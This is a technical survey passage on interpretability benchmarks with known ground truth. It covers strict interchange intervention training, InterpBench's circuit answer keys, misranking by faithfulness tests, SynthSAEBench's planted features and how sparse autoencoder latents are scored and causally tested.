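A compiled transformer's mechanism is known with certainty, but its weights are unrealistic. Researchers can get more ordinary weights by choosing a mechanism and then training a transformer by gradient descent until it computes its answers that way. The usual method is interchange intervention training (IIT), which Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2022. It needs a high-level model that already follows the mechanism (in most of what follows, a Tracr program), an untrained transformer, and an alignment that assigns each variable in the high-level model to an attention head or MLP in the transformer.

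### The three loss terms

Each training step uses two inputs, a base $b$ and a source $s$. IIT runs the program on the base but gives one variable $V$ the value it would have on the source. It then does the same in the transformer with $\Pi(V)$, the component aligned with that variable, and penalises any difference between the two outputs:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IIT}}=\sum_{b,s}\mathrm{Loss}\Big(\mathrm{IntInv}(M^H,b,s,V),\ \mathrm{IntInv}(M^L,b,s,\Pi(V))\Big)$$

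Here $M^H$ is the program, $M^L$ is the transformer, and $\mathrm{IntInv}(M,b,s,V)$ is the output of $M$ on the base after the swap. For the fraction program from the previous section, the first MLP should hold `is_x`, so copying its output from the source run into the base run should produce the predicted drop from 1/2 to 1/4.

A second term, the behaviour loss, compares the transformer's output with the correct answer $y_b$ when there is no intervention. It prevents training from producing a network that answers correctly only when its parts are being swapped.

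Neither of these two terms involves swapping the components that have no counterpart in the program, and Gupta and colleagues found that such components often contributed to the output. In their example, a program computes $3x+2$ and a network has three components, only one of them aligned with the program. Suppose the aligned component outputs $3x+2$, the other two output $x$ and $-x$, and the network adds all three. The answer is right on every input, and swapping the aligned component gives exactly the result expected from the program. But swapping the second component alone changes the answer by $s-b$. A necessity test would correctly identify this component as affecting the output, but that result would be scored as a false positive because the answer key lists the component as idle.

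Strict interchange intervention training (SIIT) adds a third term to close this gap. It picks an unaligned component $U$, copies its output from the source run, and penalises any departure from the base's correct answer:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{strict}}=\sum_{b,s}\mathrm{Loss}\Big(y_b,\ \mathrm{IntInv}(M^L,b,s,U)\Big)$$

This only stops unaligned components from passing on anything that varies between the task's inputs. They can still add a constant that later layers depend on, and they can do anything on inputs outside the task.

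### InterpBench

Gupta and colleagues used strict training to build InterpBench, a public collection of small transformers with known circuits. It started with 17 models and grew to 86 in the expanded version of the paper, with 85 from Tracr programs and one from a simplified version of the Mary-and-John circuit. The task lists contain only 84 different programs, because one that removes consecutive duplicates appears in both the 16 original Tracr tasks and the 69 later ones.

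Each transformer has up to four attention heads per layer, more than the compiled original, so that some heads can stay outside the circuit. The alignment keeps each step of the program in its original layer but assigns it to a randomly chosen head in that layer. The Mary-and-John model has six layers and a three-step circuit, which finds the repeated name, passes it on, and raises the score of every other name. Each step is aligned with a whole layer, so the known circuit is located less precisely in this model than in the others.

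Two measures are used to judge whether training has worked. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps at aligned components after which the transformer and the program give the same output. The strict version is the share of swaps at unaligned components that leave the output unchanged. Gupta and colleagues trained the 16 original Tracr models until both measures reached 100% on validation inputs. The 69 later models all score at least 99.6% on each measure, but only nine are listed at 100% on both.

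Weights trained with SIIT look more ordinary than compiled weights. For the fraction program, Gupta and colleagues measured the KL divergence between each model's weight distribution and that of a normally trained transformer. It was 6.87 for the compiled model and 0.16 for the SIIT model, where zero would mean identical distributions.

### How far the answer key holds

The training swaps activations between inputs, so the answer key should be most reliable for resample ablation. Gupta and colleagues checked this by ablating each component of the 16 models in three ways and counting how often the output changed (for numerical outputs, by at least 0.05). They also ablated everything outside the true circuit at once, which amounts to testing whether the circuit is sufficient. Four tasks show how much the results can vary.

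| Task | Circuit components, resampled | Most influential outside component, resampled | Circuit components, zeroed | Most influential outside component, zeroed | Accuracy with all outside components at their mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraction of "x" so far | 1.00 | 0.09 | 0.72 to 0.97 | 0.43 | 0% |
| Fraction of opening minus closing tokens | 0.71 to 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.82 to 0.98 | 1.00 | 52.5% |
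| Spam keywords | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 100% |
| Vowels to consonants | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.44 | 0.00 | 80.5% |

Resampling clearly separated the circuit from the idle components in all four tasks, but zero ablation often did not. In the spam task, zeroing a circuit component never changed the output, while zeroing one of the idle components sometimes did. A necessity test based on zeroing would therefore miss every circuit component in that model and wrongly identify an idle one as necessary. Mean ablation of single components gave nearly the same separation as resampling, although the circuit components had smaller effects.

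The last column is more worrying for sufficiency tests. In the fraction model, hardly any component outside the circuit matters by itself, but when all of them were replaced with their means, no answer was within 0.05 of the correct one. Accuracy rose to 84.1% when Gupta and colleagues accepted errors of up to 0.25, but that is a generous margin for a fraction between 0 and 1. On the 14 classification tasks, accuracy with only the true circuit intact ranged from 63% to 100%.

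Gupta and colleagues suggest that ablating so many components at once pushes the activations outside their normal range. The training probably contributed too, since it replaced only one unaligned component at a time in these 16 models. Gupta and colleagues also concede that the zero-ablation results may mean the circuits are "not entirely true". The chosen circuits are therefore a nearly exact ground truth for swapping one component's activation between two task inputs, but only an approximate one for other interventions. If a chosen circuit fails a mean-ablation sufficiency test here, either the test or the ground truth could be wrong.

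The listed circuit can also include too much, though this is a smaller problem. In a model that returns its input, at least one listed component never changed the output when swapped. A necessity test that correctly reported this would be marked as missing a component, so it makes sense to swap each component individually first and drop from the answer key any that never change the output.

The effects in these models are also much larger than in ordinary models. Gupta and colleagues swapped single heads in GPT-2 small on the Mary-and-John task. Heads in the published circuit changed the answer 2.8% of the time on average, compared with 0.9% for the other heads, and some heads outside the circuit had larger effects than some inside it. Most circuit components in InterpBench score near 1, so nearly every head in GPT-2 would fall below a threshold chosen there.

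### How hard it is to add models

Training one InterpBench model took about 1 to 8 hours on a single graphics card. Getting the training to converge is a bigger obstacle than computing power. When Gupta and colleagues varied the random seed and the weight on the strict term, results barely changed on some tasks and varied widely on others. Most of the 16 tasks worked with a weight between 0.4 and 1, but the fraction program needed 10.

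In the 2026 check by Tan and colleagues, 8 of 30 TracrBench candidates passed, or roughly 27%. InterpBench had already taken 59 of TracrBench's 121 programs, so the remaining ones may have been harder than average. Losing most candidates also affects calibration, because those that pass are the mechanisms that gradient descent learns easily in the prescribed form. If mechanisms with backups or many interacting parts fail more often, error rates measured on the candidates that pass will be too low.

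Tan and colleagues point out that models derived from Tracr also differ from ordinary transformers in having no normalisation layers. In a language model, these layers rescale the activation vector before it enters each component. Removing a latent changes the vector's length, so normalisation then alters the strength of everything else in it. A test on InterpBench can't reveal errors that arise this way.

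### From components to latents

The main limitation for work on SAEs is that the key shows which component carries a variable but not the variable's direction inside that component. Strict training constrains the output of a whole head or MLP, but not how the network encodes the variable within that output. In compressed compiled models, the rows of the matrix $W$ gave a reference direction for every variable. Models trained this way have no equivalent, so researchers cannot score a latent by its cosine similarity to a reference direction.

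Gupta and colleagues propose training at the level of subspaces, which would assign each variable a set of directions inside a component. This would add the directions that the ground truth currently lacks.

Even with the present key, a researcher can score latents by what happens when they are swapped. Suppose we train an SAE on the output of one aligned component. Let $x_b$ be that output on the base input, and swap only the latents in a set $S$:

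$$x_b+\sum_{i\in S}\big(f_i(s)-f_i(b)\big)v_i$$

If $S$ carries the variable, the transformer should now give the program's counterfactual answer. In the fraction model, replacing the right latents of the first MLP on "x a c x" with their values from "x a c a" should give 1/4 at the last position. Changing a latent that only damages the output would be unlikely to produce exactly 1/4.

Comparing three swaps at the same component helps to locate a failure.

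| What the researcher swaps | Likely explanation if the predicted answer does not appear |
|---|---|
| The component's whole output | The network doesn't follow the program on these inputs |
| Every latent, leaving the reconstruction error alone | The autoencoder missed part of the variable |
| Only the latents matched to the variable | The matching rule chose the wrong latents, or too few |

If all three swaps give the predicted answer but a necessity test still finds the matched latents unimportant, the autoencoder and the matching rule have both worked. Either the test is wrong, or other latents in the component carry the same variable and compensate for the ones removed. Removing every latent in the component that tracks the variable would help distinguish these two explanations.

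Latents at unaligned components serve as negative controls. Swapping them should leave the answer unchanged, so a test that identifies one as necessary has probably produced a false positive. Training doesn't fully guarantee that the answer will stay the same, because it only swapped each component's whole output. Two latents in an unaligned component could have opposite effects that cancel, like the $x$ and $-x$ in the earlier example, so that swapping only one of them changes the answer. Zeroing these latents is an even less reliable control, because zeroing an unaligned component often changed the output, as the table above shows.

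Latents in InterpBench's unaligned components are easy negatives. The hardest latents to judge in a language model are those that share a component with a causal feature but do nothing for the task. InterpBench can't supply these because its ground-truth key doesn't label which directions inside an aligned component are idle. The problem is worse for an SAE on the residual stream, because the stream sums the outputs of aligned and unaligned components, and the key can no longer be used to tell which latents belong to which.

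### Several circuits through one MLP

In *Crafting polysemantic transformer benchmarks with known circuits* (2024), Evan Anders and Adrià Garriga-Alonso tried to make models of this kind suitable for testing SAEs. They trained transformers in which several circuits pass through the same MLP, hoping to produce polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things. They designed four small tasks, two of them about parentheses, and first trained a transformer on each task separately to check that it could learn the circuit. They then trained single networks on combinations of the tasks, keeping the circuits in separate attention heads but letting them overlap in the MLPs.

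The original version of SIIT updated the weights three times per batch, once for each loss term, because a single update on the combined loss had worked less well. Anders found this troubling, since the network was in effect minimising three different functions in turn. A single update worked once he made the optimiser, the algorithm that turns gradients into weight changes, depend less on older gradients by lowering its second decay parameter from 0.999 to 0.9. He also lowered the learning rate during training and reduced the weight on the behaviour loss from 1 to 0.4, because he thought matching the program was the hardest part to learn.

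The change to the strict term matters most for necessity tests. If training swaps only one idle component at a time, two heads meant to be idle could learn to back each other up, so that the network can rely on either one while the other is disturbed. The testbed would then contain the "or" problem, and its answer key would wrongly list both heads as idle. Anders and Garriga-Alonso instead included each unaligned component in the swap with a probability of 50%, so that training often disturbed both heads together. Anders describes the backup behaviour as speculation, and the original models may not have had it. Gupta and colleagues nevertheless adopted random subsets and the single update for InterpBench's 69 later models.

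The project stopped before it reached SAEs. Anders and Garriga-Alonso released the models but had no chance to test whether the neurons were polysemantic. They could have forced polysemanticity by assigning several variables to the same neurons, but chose not to because they wanted it to arise naturally in training.

Polysemantic neurons would not be enough to show superposition either. A network can store two features at right angles in two dimensions but rotated away from the neurons, so that both neurons respond to both features. With only a few small tasks to learn, an MLP may have enough dimensions to do without superposition. The models could still be useful in that case. If one task's circuit can be idle while another's is active, a researcher could check whether ablating a latent damages only the task it belongs to, which is impossible in a single-task model.

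### When the better circuit gets the lower score

No one appears to have used these models to calibrate necessity or sufficiency tests on latents, but Geng, Zhang and colleagues check a sufficiency test on whole circuits in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (October 2026). They ask whether such a test can score the worse of two circuits of the same size higher. The study uses no SAE or matching rule, so any error must come from the test, the answer key or the definition of "worse".

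They treated a circuit as a set of connections between components and took ten of InterpBench's largest classification circuits. The connections InterpBench lists omit part of the computation, so they included every outgoing connection of each component in the circuit. In one task this turned 30 listed connections into 587. They then made rival circuits by removing some connections and adding the same number from outside the circuit, replacing between one connection and 75% of them.

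Geng and colleagues gave each circuit two scores. For the usual faithfulness score, they kept the circuit's connections, replaced the signals on all the others, and measured how closely the output probabilities matched those of the intact model. The second score, $Q$, is the share of separate prompts on which the circuit gives the same answer as the intact model. They computed faithfulness with resampled, mean and zero replacements, but $Q$ only with resampling. A pair of circuits counts as misranked when the one with the higher $Q$ has the lower faithfulness.

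Adding up their counts over the ten tasks gives the following rates. The losses are in percentage points of $Q$ and cover only the misranked pairs.

| Replacement | Known circuit against a rival: misranked | Median loss | Rival against rival: misranked | Range across tasks | Median loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resampling | 2.8% | 0.11 | 3.1% | 0.7% to 16.3% | 0.52 |
| Mean | 4.7% | 0.41 | 6.0% | 1.1% to 21.6% | 1.54 |
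| Zero | 30.5% | 7.15 | 33.2% | 8.4% to 70.2% | 13.67 |

Errors that involve the known circuit are rare and small under resampling but can be very large under zero ablation. In a task that swaps neighbouring elements of a list, the known circuit agrees with the intact model on 99.9% of answers. Thirty rival circuits that shared only a quarter of its connections agreed with the model on about 11% of answers on average, yet all of them had better faithfulness scores than the known circuit under zero ablation.

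Some of this could come from the way InterpBench models are trained, since strict training never exposes them to zeroed activations. But Geng and colleagues also repeated the experiment on four tasks in ordinarily trained language models, three of them in GPT-2 small, using circuits published by other researchers. Pooling the counts from those tasks gives rates between rivals of 5.7% under resampling, 15.5% under mean ablation and 32.1% under zero ablation. The zero-ablation rate is almost the same as on InterpBench and the other two are roughly double or more, so InterpBench's training can't be the whole explanation.

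The main weakness of the study is how it defines the better circuit. $Q$ is itself measured by resampling, so the mean and zero rows partly measure how often those ablations give a different result from resampling. Someone who trusted mean ablation more could attribute the same differences to errors in resampling. The resampling row avoids this problem because both scores use the same kind of replacement. The scores in that row differ mainly because faithfulness changes with every shift in the output probabilities, while $Q$ changes only when the top answer does.

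A high $Q$ also doesn't mean that a circuit is closer to the true mechanism, as Geng and colleagues acknowledge. They ran four automated circuit-finding methods on the same tasks. One of these, EAP-IG, ranks connections by gradients, and its circuits had a higher average $Q$ than the known circuit on nine of the ten InterpBench tasks and tied on the tenth. In those comparisons the built-in mechanism usually counts as the worse circuit, and a faithfulness score that ranks it higher is recorded as wrong. With InterpBench, the study could have compared circuits more directly by counting the connections each shares with the answer key, but it does not use that count to decide which circuit is better.

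This objection is weaker for the hand-edited rivals. In that comparison, the known circuits scored between 97.3% and 100% on $Q$, and average $Q$ generally fell as more of their connections were replaced, so $Q$ and the answer key mostly agree. A score that ranks a circuit with 11% agreement above one with 99.9% is also hard to defend under any ordinary definition of "better".

Geng and colleagues attribute the misrankings to context distortion. Replacing the signals outside a circuit changes the inputs to the components inside it, and a circuit may score well because it happens to work with those replacements. To test this, they chose 100 misranked pairs from the automated methods' outputs whose $Q$ values differed by at least half a point. They then restored the intact model's signals on some of the excluded connections and checked whether the circuit with the higher original $Q$ now ranked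 higher on faithfulness. It did in 96 of the 100 cases, including 47 of the 50 from InterpBench. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the eligible groups of connections was enough.

The experiment shows that the ranking depends on the surrounding signals, but the 96% figure overstates the support for the explanation. Geng and colleagues tried up to 50 different restorations per pair and counted the pair as repaired if any one worked on both the search prompts and a second set. They ran no matched random controls. If many rankings are fragile, trying that many restorations could reverse correct ones almost as easily. They could have tested this by running the same search on pairs that faithfulness had ranked correctly and counting how many became wrong, which would show how much of the effect is specific to misranked pairs.

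## Planting features in synthetic activations and matching latents to them

The compiled and trained models described so far have known mechanisms but few features, and the trained ones don't provide a direction for each variable. Researchers who want thousands of features with exactly known directions can generate synthetic activations without using a model.

To do this, they choose a unit vector $d_i$ for every feature. For each sample they decide at random which features fire ($z_i$ is 1 or 0) and how strongly ($c_i$), and add everything up with a fixed offset $b$:

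$$x = b+\sum_i z_i\,c_i\,d_i$$

They then train an SAE on the sums alone and compare what it learned with the $d_i$ and $z_i$. Reconstruction accuracy can't replace that comparison because one blended latent can rebuild an activation as well as two separate ones, as with the twin variables in the fraction program.

### SynthSAEBench-16k

Most earlier experiments with planted features used fewer than ten independent features, or a design that appeared in only one paper. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) provides a standard generator with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. About 34 of these features fire on an average sample.

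| Ingredient | Setting | What it imitates |
|---|---|---|
| Directions | Random unit vectors, pushed slightly apart | Superposition |
| Firing frequency | From 40% of samples down to 0.05%, falling as a power of the feature's rank | A few common concepts and many rare ones |
| Hierarchy | 128 trees, each with three levels of four-way branching below its root, covering 10,880 features | A golden retriever is a dog, and a dog is an animal |
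| Exclusion | At most one child of the same parent fires | One animal can't be both a dog and a bird |
| Correlation | Weak, from 25 shared random factors | Concepts that tend to occur together |
| Strength | Averages between 5 and 4, with a child's strength scaled by its parent's | Concepts that are present to a greater or lesser degree |
| Length of $x$ | 28 on average | Layer 10 of Pythia-160M, a small open language model |

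To make firings correlated, the generator draws one normally distributed number per feature, with the chosen correlations between them, and turns on each feature whose number exceeds its threshold. A feature that should fire 10% of the time has a threshold of about 1.28. The hierarchy then switches off any child whose parent is off. A child meant to fire on 5% of samples, under a parent that fires on 20%, would end up at 1%, so the generator first raises its chance to 25%. The generator also corrects for firings lost to siblings.

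On average, each feature has a cosine similarity of about 0.15 with its closest neighbour. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that a billion features would overlap about this much in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B. They call the benchmark a lower-bound test, meaning that an SAE design that fails here, where features really are linear directions, is unlikely to work on a real model. That argument is weaker for large models. By their own calculations, even ten trillion features in 6,000 dimensions would overlap by less than 0.1, so a large model could be easier than the benchmark in this respect.

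They recommend SAEs with 4,096 latents, a quarter of the number of features, arguing that SAEs for language models are always too small to capture everything the model represents. Training one takes 15 to 20 minutes on a single high-end graphics card.

### Scoring directions

Once the SAE is trained, someone has to decide which latent corresponds to which feature. Take three features at right angles and three latents with these cosines:

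| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent 1 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0 |
| Latent 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Latent 3 | 0 | 0.28 | 0.96 |

Latent 1 blends A and B, while latents 2 and 3 both point at C.

Mean maximum cosine similarity takes each feature's best cosine with any latent and averages over the features:

$$\mathrm{MMCS}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_j\ \cos(d_i,v_j)$$

In the example this is (0.69 + 0.72 + 1)/3, or 0.80. Latent 1 counts twice, once for A and once for B, and the duplicate of C does not lower the score. A stricter variant counts the features whose best cosine exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 0.8, only C passes, so by this measure the dictionary has recovered a third of the features.

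One-to-one assignment lets each latent serve only one feature. The Hungarian algorithm finds the pairing with the largest total similarity, and SynthSAEBench reports the average over the pairs as the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), where $L$ is the number of latents and $N$ the number of features:

$$\mathrm{MCC}=\frac{1}{\min(L,N)}\sum_{(i,j)\,\in\,\text{pairs}}|\cos(d_i,v_j)|$$

The best pairing is latent 1 with A, latent 2 with C and latent 3 with B, which gives (0.69 + 1 + 0.28)/3, or 0.66. It matches latent 1 with its second-best feature because that raises the total. It also matches B with a latent that points almost entirely at C, so ablating "the latent for B" would mostly remove C. A researcher can avoid this by setting a minimum cosine for each pair before running a causal test.

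The absolute value in the formula can also produce false matches. A latent that points directly away from a feature scores 1, but because latents only fire with positive strength, it can only push the activation in the direction opposite the feature.

Papers also use "MCC" for other measures. In *Towards Nonlinear Disentanglement in Natural Data with Temporal Sparse Coding* (2020), it is a correlation between the values of the true and learned factors. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) pairs latents from two training runs by the cosine of their decoder directions but uses "MCC" for the correlation between their firing strengths. An MCC of 0.7 may therefore measure the similarity of directions in one paper and the correlation of firing strengths in another.

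### Scoring firing

To evaluate when latents fire, SynthSAEBench treats each latent as a detector for the feature whose direction is closest to its own. Precision ($P$) is the share of the latent's firings on which the feature is present, and recall ($R$) is the share of the feature's occurrences on which the latent fires. F1 combines the two as $2PR/(P+R)$, which is low if either is low.

Suppose A fires on 10 of 100 samples, B on a different 10, and C on 20, five of which it shares with B.

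| Latent | Fires on | Closest feature | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The 20 samples with A or B | B | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 2 | The 15 with C but not B | C | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| 3 | The 5 with both B and C | C | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.40 |

The average F1 is 0.64. No latent has A as its closest feature, although the one-to-one rule matched A to latent 1. A researcher who wanted to test A would therefore test a blended latent under the one-to-one rule and have no latent to test under the closest-feature rule. SynthSAEBench measures such gaps with a uniqueness score, the number of different closest features divided by the number of latents, which is 2/3 here.

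Low recall and low precision also cause different errors in a causal test. When recall is low, removing the latent leaves the feature in place on most samples, so the feature looks less necessary than it is. Removing a latent with low precision disturbs samples that don't contain the feature.

### When direction and firing disagree

An SAE can recover every feature direction correctly and still have its latents fire at the wrong times. Suppose three latents match features A, B and C perfectly, and we shuffle their decoder directions so that the latent that fires for A writes B, the one for B writes C, and the one for C writes A. The dictionary still contains the same three directions, so MMCS and MCC are both 1. If the features never fire together, F1 is 0 because each latent fires only when the feature whose direction it writes is off.

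Training wouldn't produce anything so extreme, because the reconstruction would be terrible, but milder disagreements do occur. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, trained 35 SAEs on SynthSAEBench data, varying how many latents fire per sample. In most designs, F1 peaked and then fell as that number grew, while MCC stayed high. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made firing strengths more variable, which raised MCC and lowered F1 for every SAE. Their explanation is that occasional strong firings make a direction easier to learn, while weak firings are hard to tell from the interference of other features.

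*When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) states the general result that how closely two latents align in direction and how similarly they fire can vary independently, even when reconstruction is exact. A high cosine may also be weak evidence of what an SAE has learned. *Feature Lottery?* (2026) reports a one-to-one matched cosine of 0.895 between an SAE's decoder at random initialisation and after training on Pythia-160M. It concludes that researchers should identify a latent by the tokens it fires on.

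For causal tests, a latent has to match a planted feature in both its firing and its direction. Ablating latent $i$ subtracts $f_i(x)\,v_i$, so the firing determines when the ablation acts and the direction determines what it removes.

### What SynthSAEBench found

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five kinds of SAE with five random seeds each, at settings from 15 to 45 active latents per sample:

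- Standard SAEs use the sparsity penalty.
- BatchTopK SAEs keep the strongest activations across a whole batch of samples, so that one sample can use more latents than another.
- JumpReLU SAEs learn a separate firing threshold for each latent.
- Matryoshka SAEs must also reconstruct the input from just their first 128, 512 or 2,048 latents, which pushes general concepts into the early ones.
- Matching Pursuit SAEs choose latents one at a time, each time taking the one that best fits whatever is still unexplained.

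None of the SAEs came close to recovering all the features. Matryoshka SAEs had the best MCC and F1, peaking at about 0.88, although their reconstruction was poor. JumpReLU and BatchTopK came next and were nearly tied. In Chanin's later set of 35 SAEs, MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Letting more latents fire raised recall and lowered precision in every design.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also trained a supervised linear classifier for each of the 4,096 most frequent features, and these classifiers reached an average F1 of 0.974. Linear methods could therefore read these features from the activations, so the shortfall comes from the SAEs.

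A perfect score is possible even with the small dictionary. Chanin built an oracle whose 4,096 latents are the first 4,096 true features, and it scores 1 on both MCC and F1. But minimizing reconstruction error can lead a small SAE away from this solution, because a latent that blends several features can capture some of what the dictionary has no room for. In *Sparse but Wrong* (2025), the same two researchers had found in toy models that latents also mix true features when the number of active latents is set too low or too high. The latents overlapped least with one another at the correct number, which is useful because researchers can measure that overlap in a real model without knowing its true features.

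The most surprising result was that Matching Pursuit had the best reconstruction of the five designs but poor MCC and F1 scores. To find out why, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso shrank the space from 1,536 dimensions to as few as 256, which forces the same features to overlap more. As overlap increased, Matching Pursuit's MCC and F1 fell, but it explained more of the variance, while every other design explained less.

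They think it exploits accidental overlaps. Each choice leaves some remainder unexplained, and in a crowded space some latent usually happens to point roughly along it. Using that latent reduces the error even if the feature it stands for is absent. In a language model, this would have looked like progress, because researchers could have seen only the reconstruction.

The ranking held when they varied the correlations, the firing rates and the depth of the hierarchy, with one exception. When firing strengths varied widely, the standard SAE had the best MCC, and they don't know why.

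### The synthetic test in "Sanity Checks"

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used a simpler generator and got much worse results. They planted 3,200 independent features in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active per sample, and gave each SAE 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active per sample. They counted a feature as recovered if its cosine similarity with at least one latent exceeded 0.8.

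They compared BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka with plain TopK, which keeps a fixed number of latents on every sample. In the constant setting, every feature fires on 0.625% of samples. In the heavy-tailed setting, rates range from about 6% to about 3 in a million.

| Setting | BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka | TopK |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | Almost none recovered (3 of 3,200 for BatchTopK) | 99.9% recovered |
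| Heavy-tailed | 7 to 9% recovered | 43% recovered |

The three failing designs still explained about 67% of the variance in the constant setting, and all four explained about 71% in the heavy-tailed one. Korznikov and colleagues treat this as strong reconstruction that hides a failure to learn. "Strong" is an overstatement, since their own SAEs on Gemma-2-2B explain 85%. But TopK's success in the constant setting shows that a nearly perfect solution existed with this many latents, and the other three designs settled on worse ones. They attribute the difference to TopK's hard limit, which leaves less room for alternative solutions. The advantage did not carry over when they trained TopK on a language model, and they now regard it as a product of the simplified setup.

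The heavy-tailed result is less dramatic than its percentages suggest, because the SAEs recovered almost exclusively the most frequent features. Given the distribution of firing rates, the top 7 to 9% of features account for 50 to 59% of all firings, and the top 43% for nearly 99%. If the SAEs recovered exactly the most frequent features, TopK missed more than half the features but only about 1% of firings. Both figures matter for causal claims, because a researcher who picks latents by how often they fire will usually pick recovered features, while one studying a rare behaviour may need a feature that the SAE never learned.

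### Why the two papers give different pictures

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso report imperfect but substantial recovery, while Korznikov and colleagues report near-total failure for most designs. Part of the gap comes from scoring, since a feature whose best cosine is 0.7 adds 0.7 to an average but nothing to a count with a threshold of 0.8. MCC also averages over only the 4,096 matched pairs and leaves out the 12,288 unmatched features, whereas Korznikov and colleagues divide by all 3,200 features, including the rarest. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, warns against treating the two papers' figures as a common recovery rate.

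The synthetic data in *Sanity Checks* and SynthSAEBench also differ. When $n$ other features are active in random directions in $D$ dimensions, their combined interference along any one feature's direction is typically about $\sqrt{n/D}$ times the strength of a single feature. This ratio is 0.44 for the generator in *Sanity Checks* and 0.21 for SynthSAEBench. About half the features in the heavy-tailed setting of *Sanity Checks* are also rarer than the rarest one in SynthSAEBench. But the features in *Sanity Checks* are independent, so they lack the hierarchy and correlation that make SynthSAEBench hard.

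Running both sets of SAEs on the same data should show how much the generator matters, and Korznikov and colleagues ran their four designs on SynthSAEBench.

| Design | Explained variance, 20 active latents | MMCS, 20 active | Explained variance, 100 active | MMCS, 100 active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.897 | 0.644 | 0.947 | 0.825 |
| JumpReLU | 0.844 | 0.441 | 0.889 | 0.499 |
| BatchTopK | 0.799 | 0.322 | 0.891 | 0.489 |
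| Matryoshka | 0.773 | 0.309 | 0.840 | 0.375 |

Matryoshka ranks first in one paper and last in the other, although both use the same generator, so the data can't fully explain the difference. TopK leads in only one of the papers because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso didn't include it among the five designs they tested. They also adjusted the training to suit synthetic data. For Matryoshka, they added a loss term that revives latents that have stopped firing, which improved the results, especially when few latents were active.

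The dictionaries probably also differed in size. If 4,096 latents represented 16,384 features, each latent would correspond to four features on average, and a latent shared equally among four features at right angles has a cosine of 0.5 with each. TopK's average of 0.825 is well above that, so either the dictionary was larger than Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend or the average covers fewer features. Until someone trains all the designs with the same recipe and size and scores them the same way, these results are weak evidence about which SAE recovers features best. They are better evidence that good reconstruction doesn't guarantee recovery, since both papers found this using different generators and scores.

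### No behaviour to test

No later layer takes these synthetic activations as input, so necessity and sufficiency scores are undefined. A latent that matches its feature's direction exactly and has a perfect F1 score has recovered the feature, but the feature doesn't yet have any downstream effect.

*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* argues that cosine similarity can't distinguish a useful latent from one that almost never fires because other latents outcompete it, and that only an intervention can. With planted features, recall would also reveal this fault, because the researcher knows when each feature is present. But recall doesn't measure whether ablating the latent would change an output. To measure that, researchers have to add a readout (a rule that computes an output from chosen planted features) and then intervene on the latents matched to those features.

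## Intervening on planted features: when a matched latent has no causal effect

Bal added such a readout in July 2026, in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*. The audit uses a toy network that compresses 32 features into 8 dimensions and then tries to restore them. If $a_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ and $W_i$ is its direction, the network computes

$$h=\sum_i a_i W_i,\qquad y_i=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_i\cdot h+\beta_i)$$

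The network learns its directions in training, but its weights give them exactly, so they can serve as ground truth. The network represents 22 of the 32 features well. The output $y_i$ serves as the behaviour that feature $i$ causes.

Bal trained two TopK SAEs on $h$, each with 128 latents. One keeps 4 latents per input and works well, while the other keeps 13 and is deliberately poor. For each feature, Bal took the latent whose decoder direction had the largest absolute cosine similarity with $W_i$ and counted the feature as recovered if that value was at least 0.90.

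The audit then measures how often the matched latent $j$ fires on $N=500$ inputs where feature $i$ is the only one present:

$$F_{ij}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[\,|f_j(h_n)|>\varepsilon\,\big]$$

On the same kind of input, it sets the latent to zero and compares the drop in the feature's own output with the average movement of all the other outputs. This is the ablation specificity:

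$$A_{ij}=\frac{\overline{\,y_i-y_i^{\setminus j}\,}}{\overline{\,|y_k-y_k^{\setminus j}|\,}_{\,k\neq i}}$$

The steering specificity test uses inputs where feature $i$ is absent. It forces latent $j$ to a fixed value with the same sign as the latent's cosine with $W_i$, then compares the rise in $y_i$ with the change in the other outputs.

A specificity near 1 means that the intervention changed the target output about as much as it changed the others. A high value means that the effect was selective, but not necessarily large. If the target output falls from 1 to 0.98 and the others change by 0.0001 on average, the specificity is 200, even though the latent accounts for only 2% of the behaviour.

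### One latent for two opposite features

In the good SAE, two latents are each the best match for two features.

| Feature | Matched latent | Signed cosine | Fires when the feature is present | Ablation specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78 | above 0.999 | 100% | 535 |
| 8 | 78 | −0.9997 | 0% | 0 |
| 0 | 22 | above 0.999 | 100% | 347 |
| 5 | 22 | −0.9998 | 0% | 0 |

The toy network stores features 1 and 8 in opposite directions (cosine −0.9998), and does the same with features 0 and 5. Such antipodal pairs let two features share one dimension, with little interference if the two are rarely active together.

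To explain the results in the table, suppose feature 1 points along (1, 0), feature 8 along (−1, 0), and latent 78 along (1, 0). When feature 8 is present alone at strength 1, the activation is (−1, 0). The encoder computes a negative number, which ReLU turns into zero. The latent is already off, so setting it to zero changes nothing. But setting it to −1 adds (−1, 0), which is feature 8's direction, so the output for feature 8 rises. Bal measured a steering specificity of 310 for this intervention and 203 for the same intervention on feature 5.

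Steering a matched latent with the wrong sign can make it appear to have no effect. Bal's first steering code always pushed latents in the positive direction. On a check model whose true match pointed in the opposite direction, this pushed the output below zero, ReLU clipped it, and the measured effect was exactly 0. The later code therefore requires a sign for every match.

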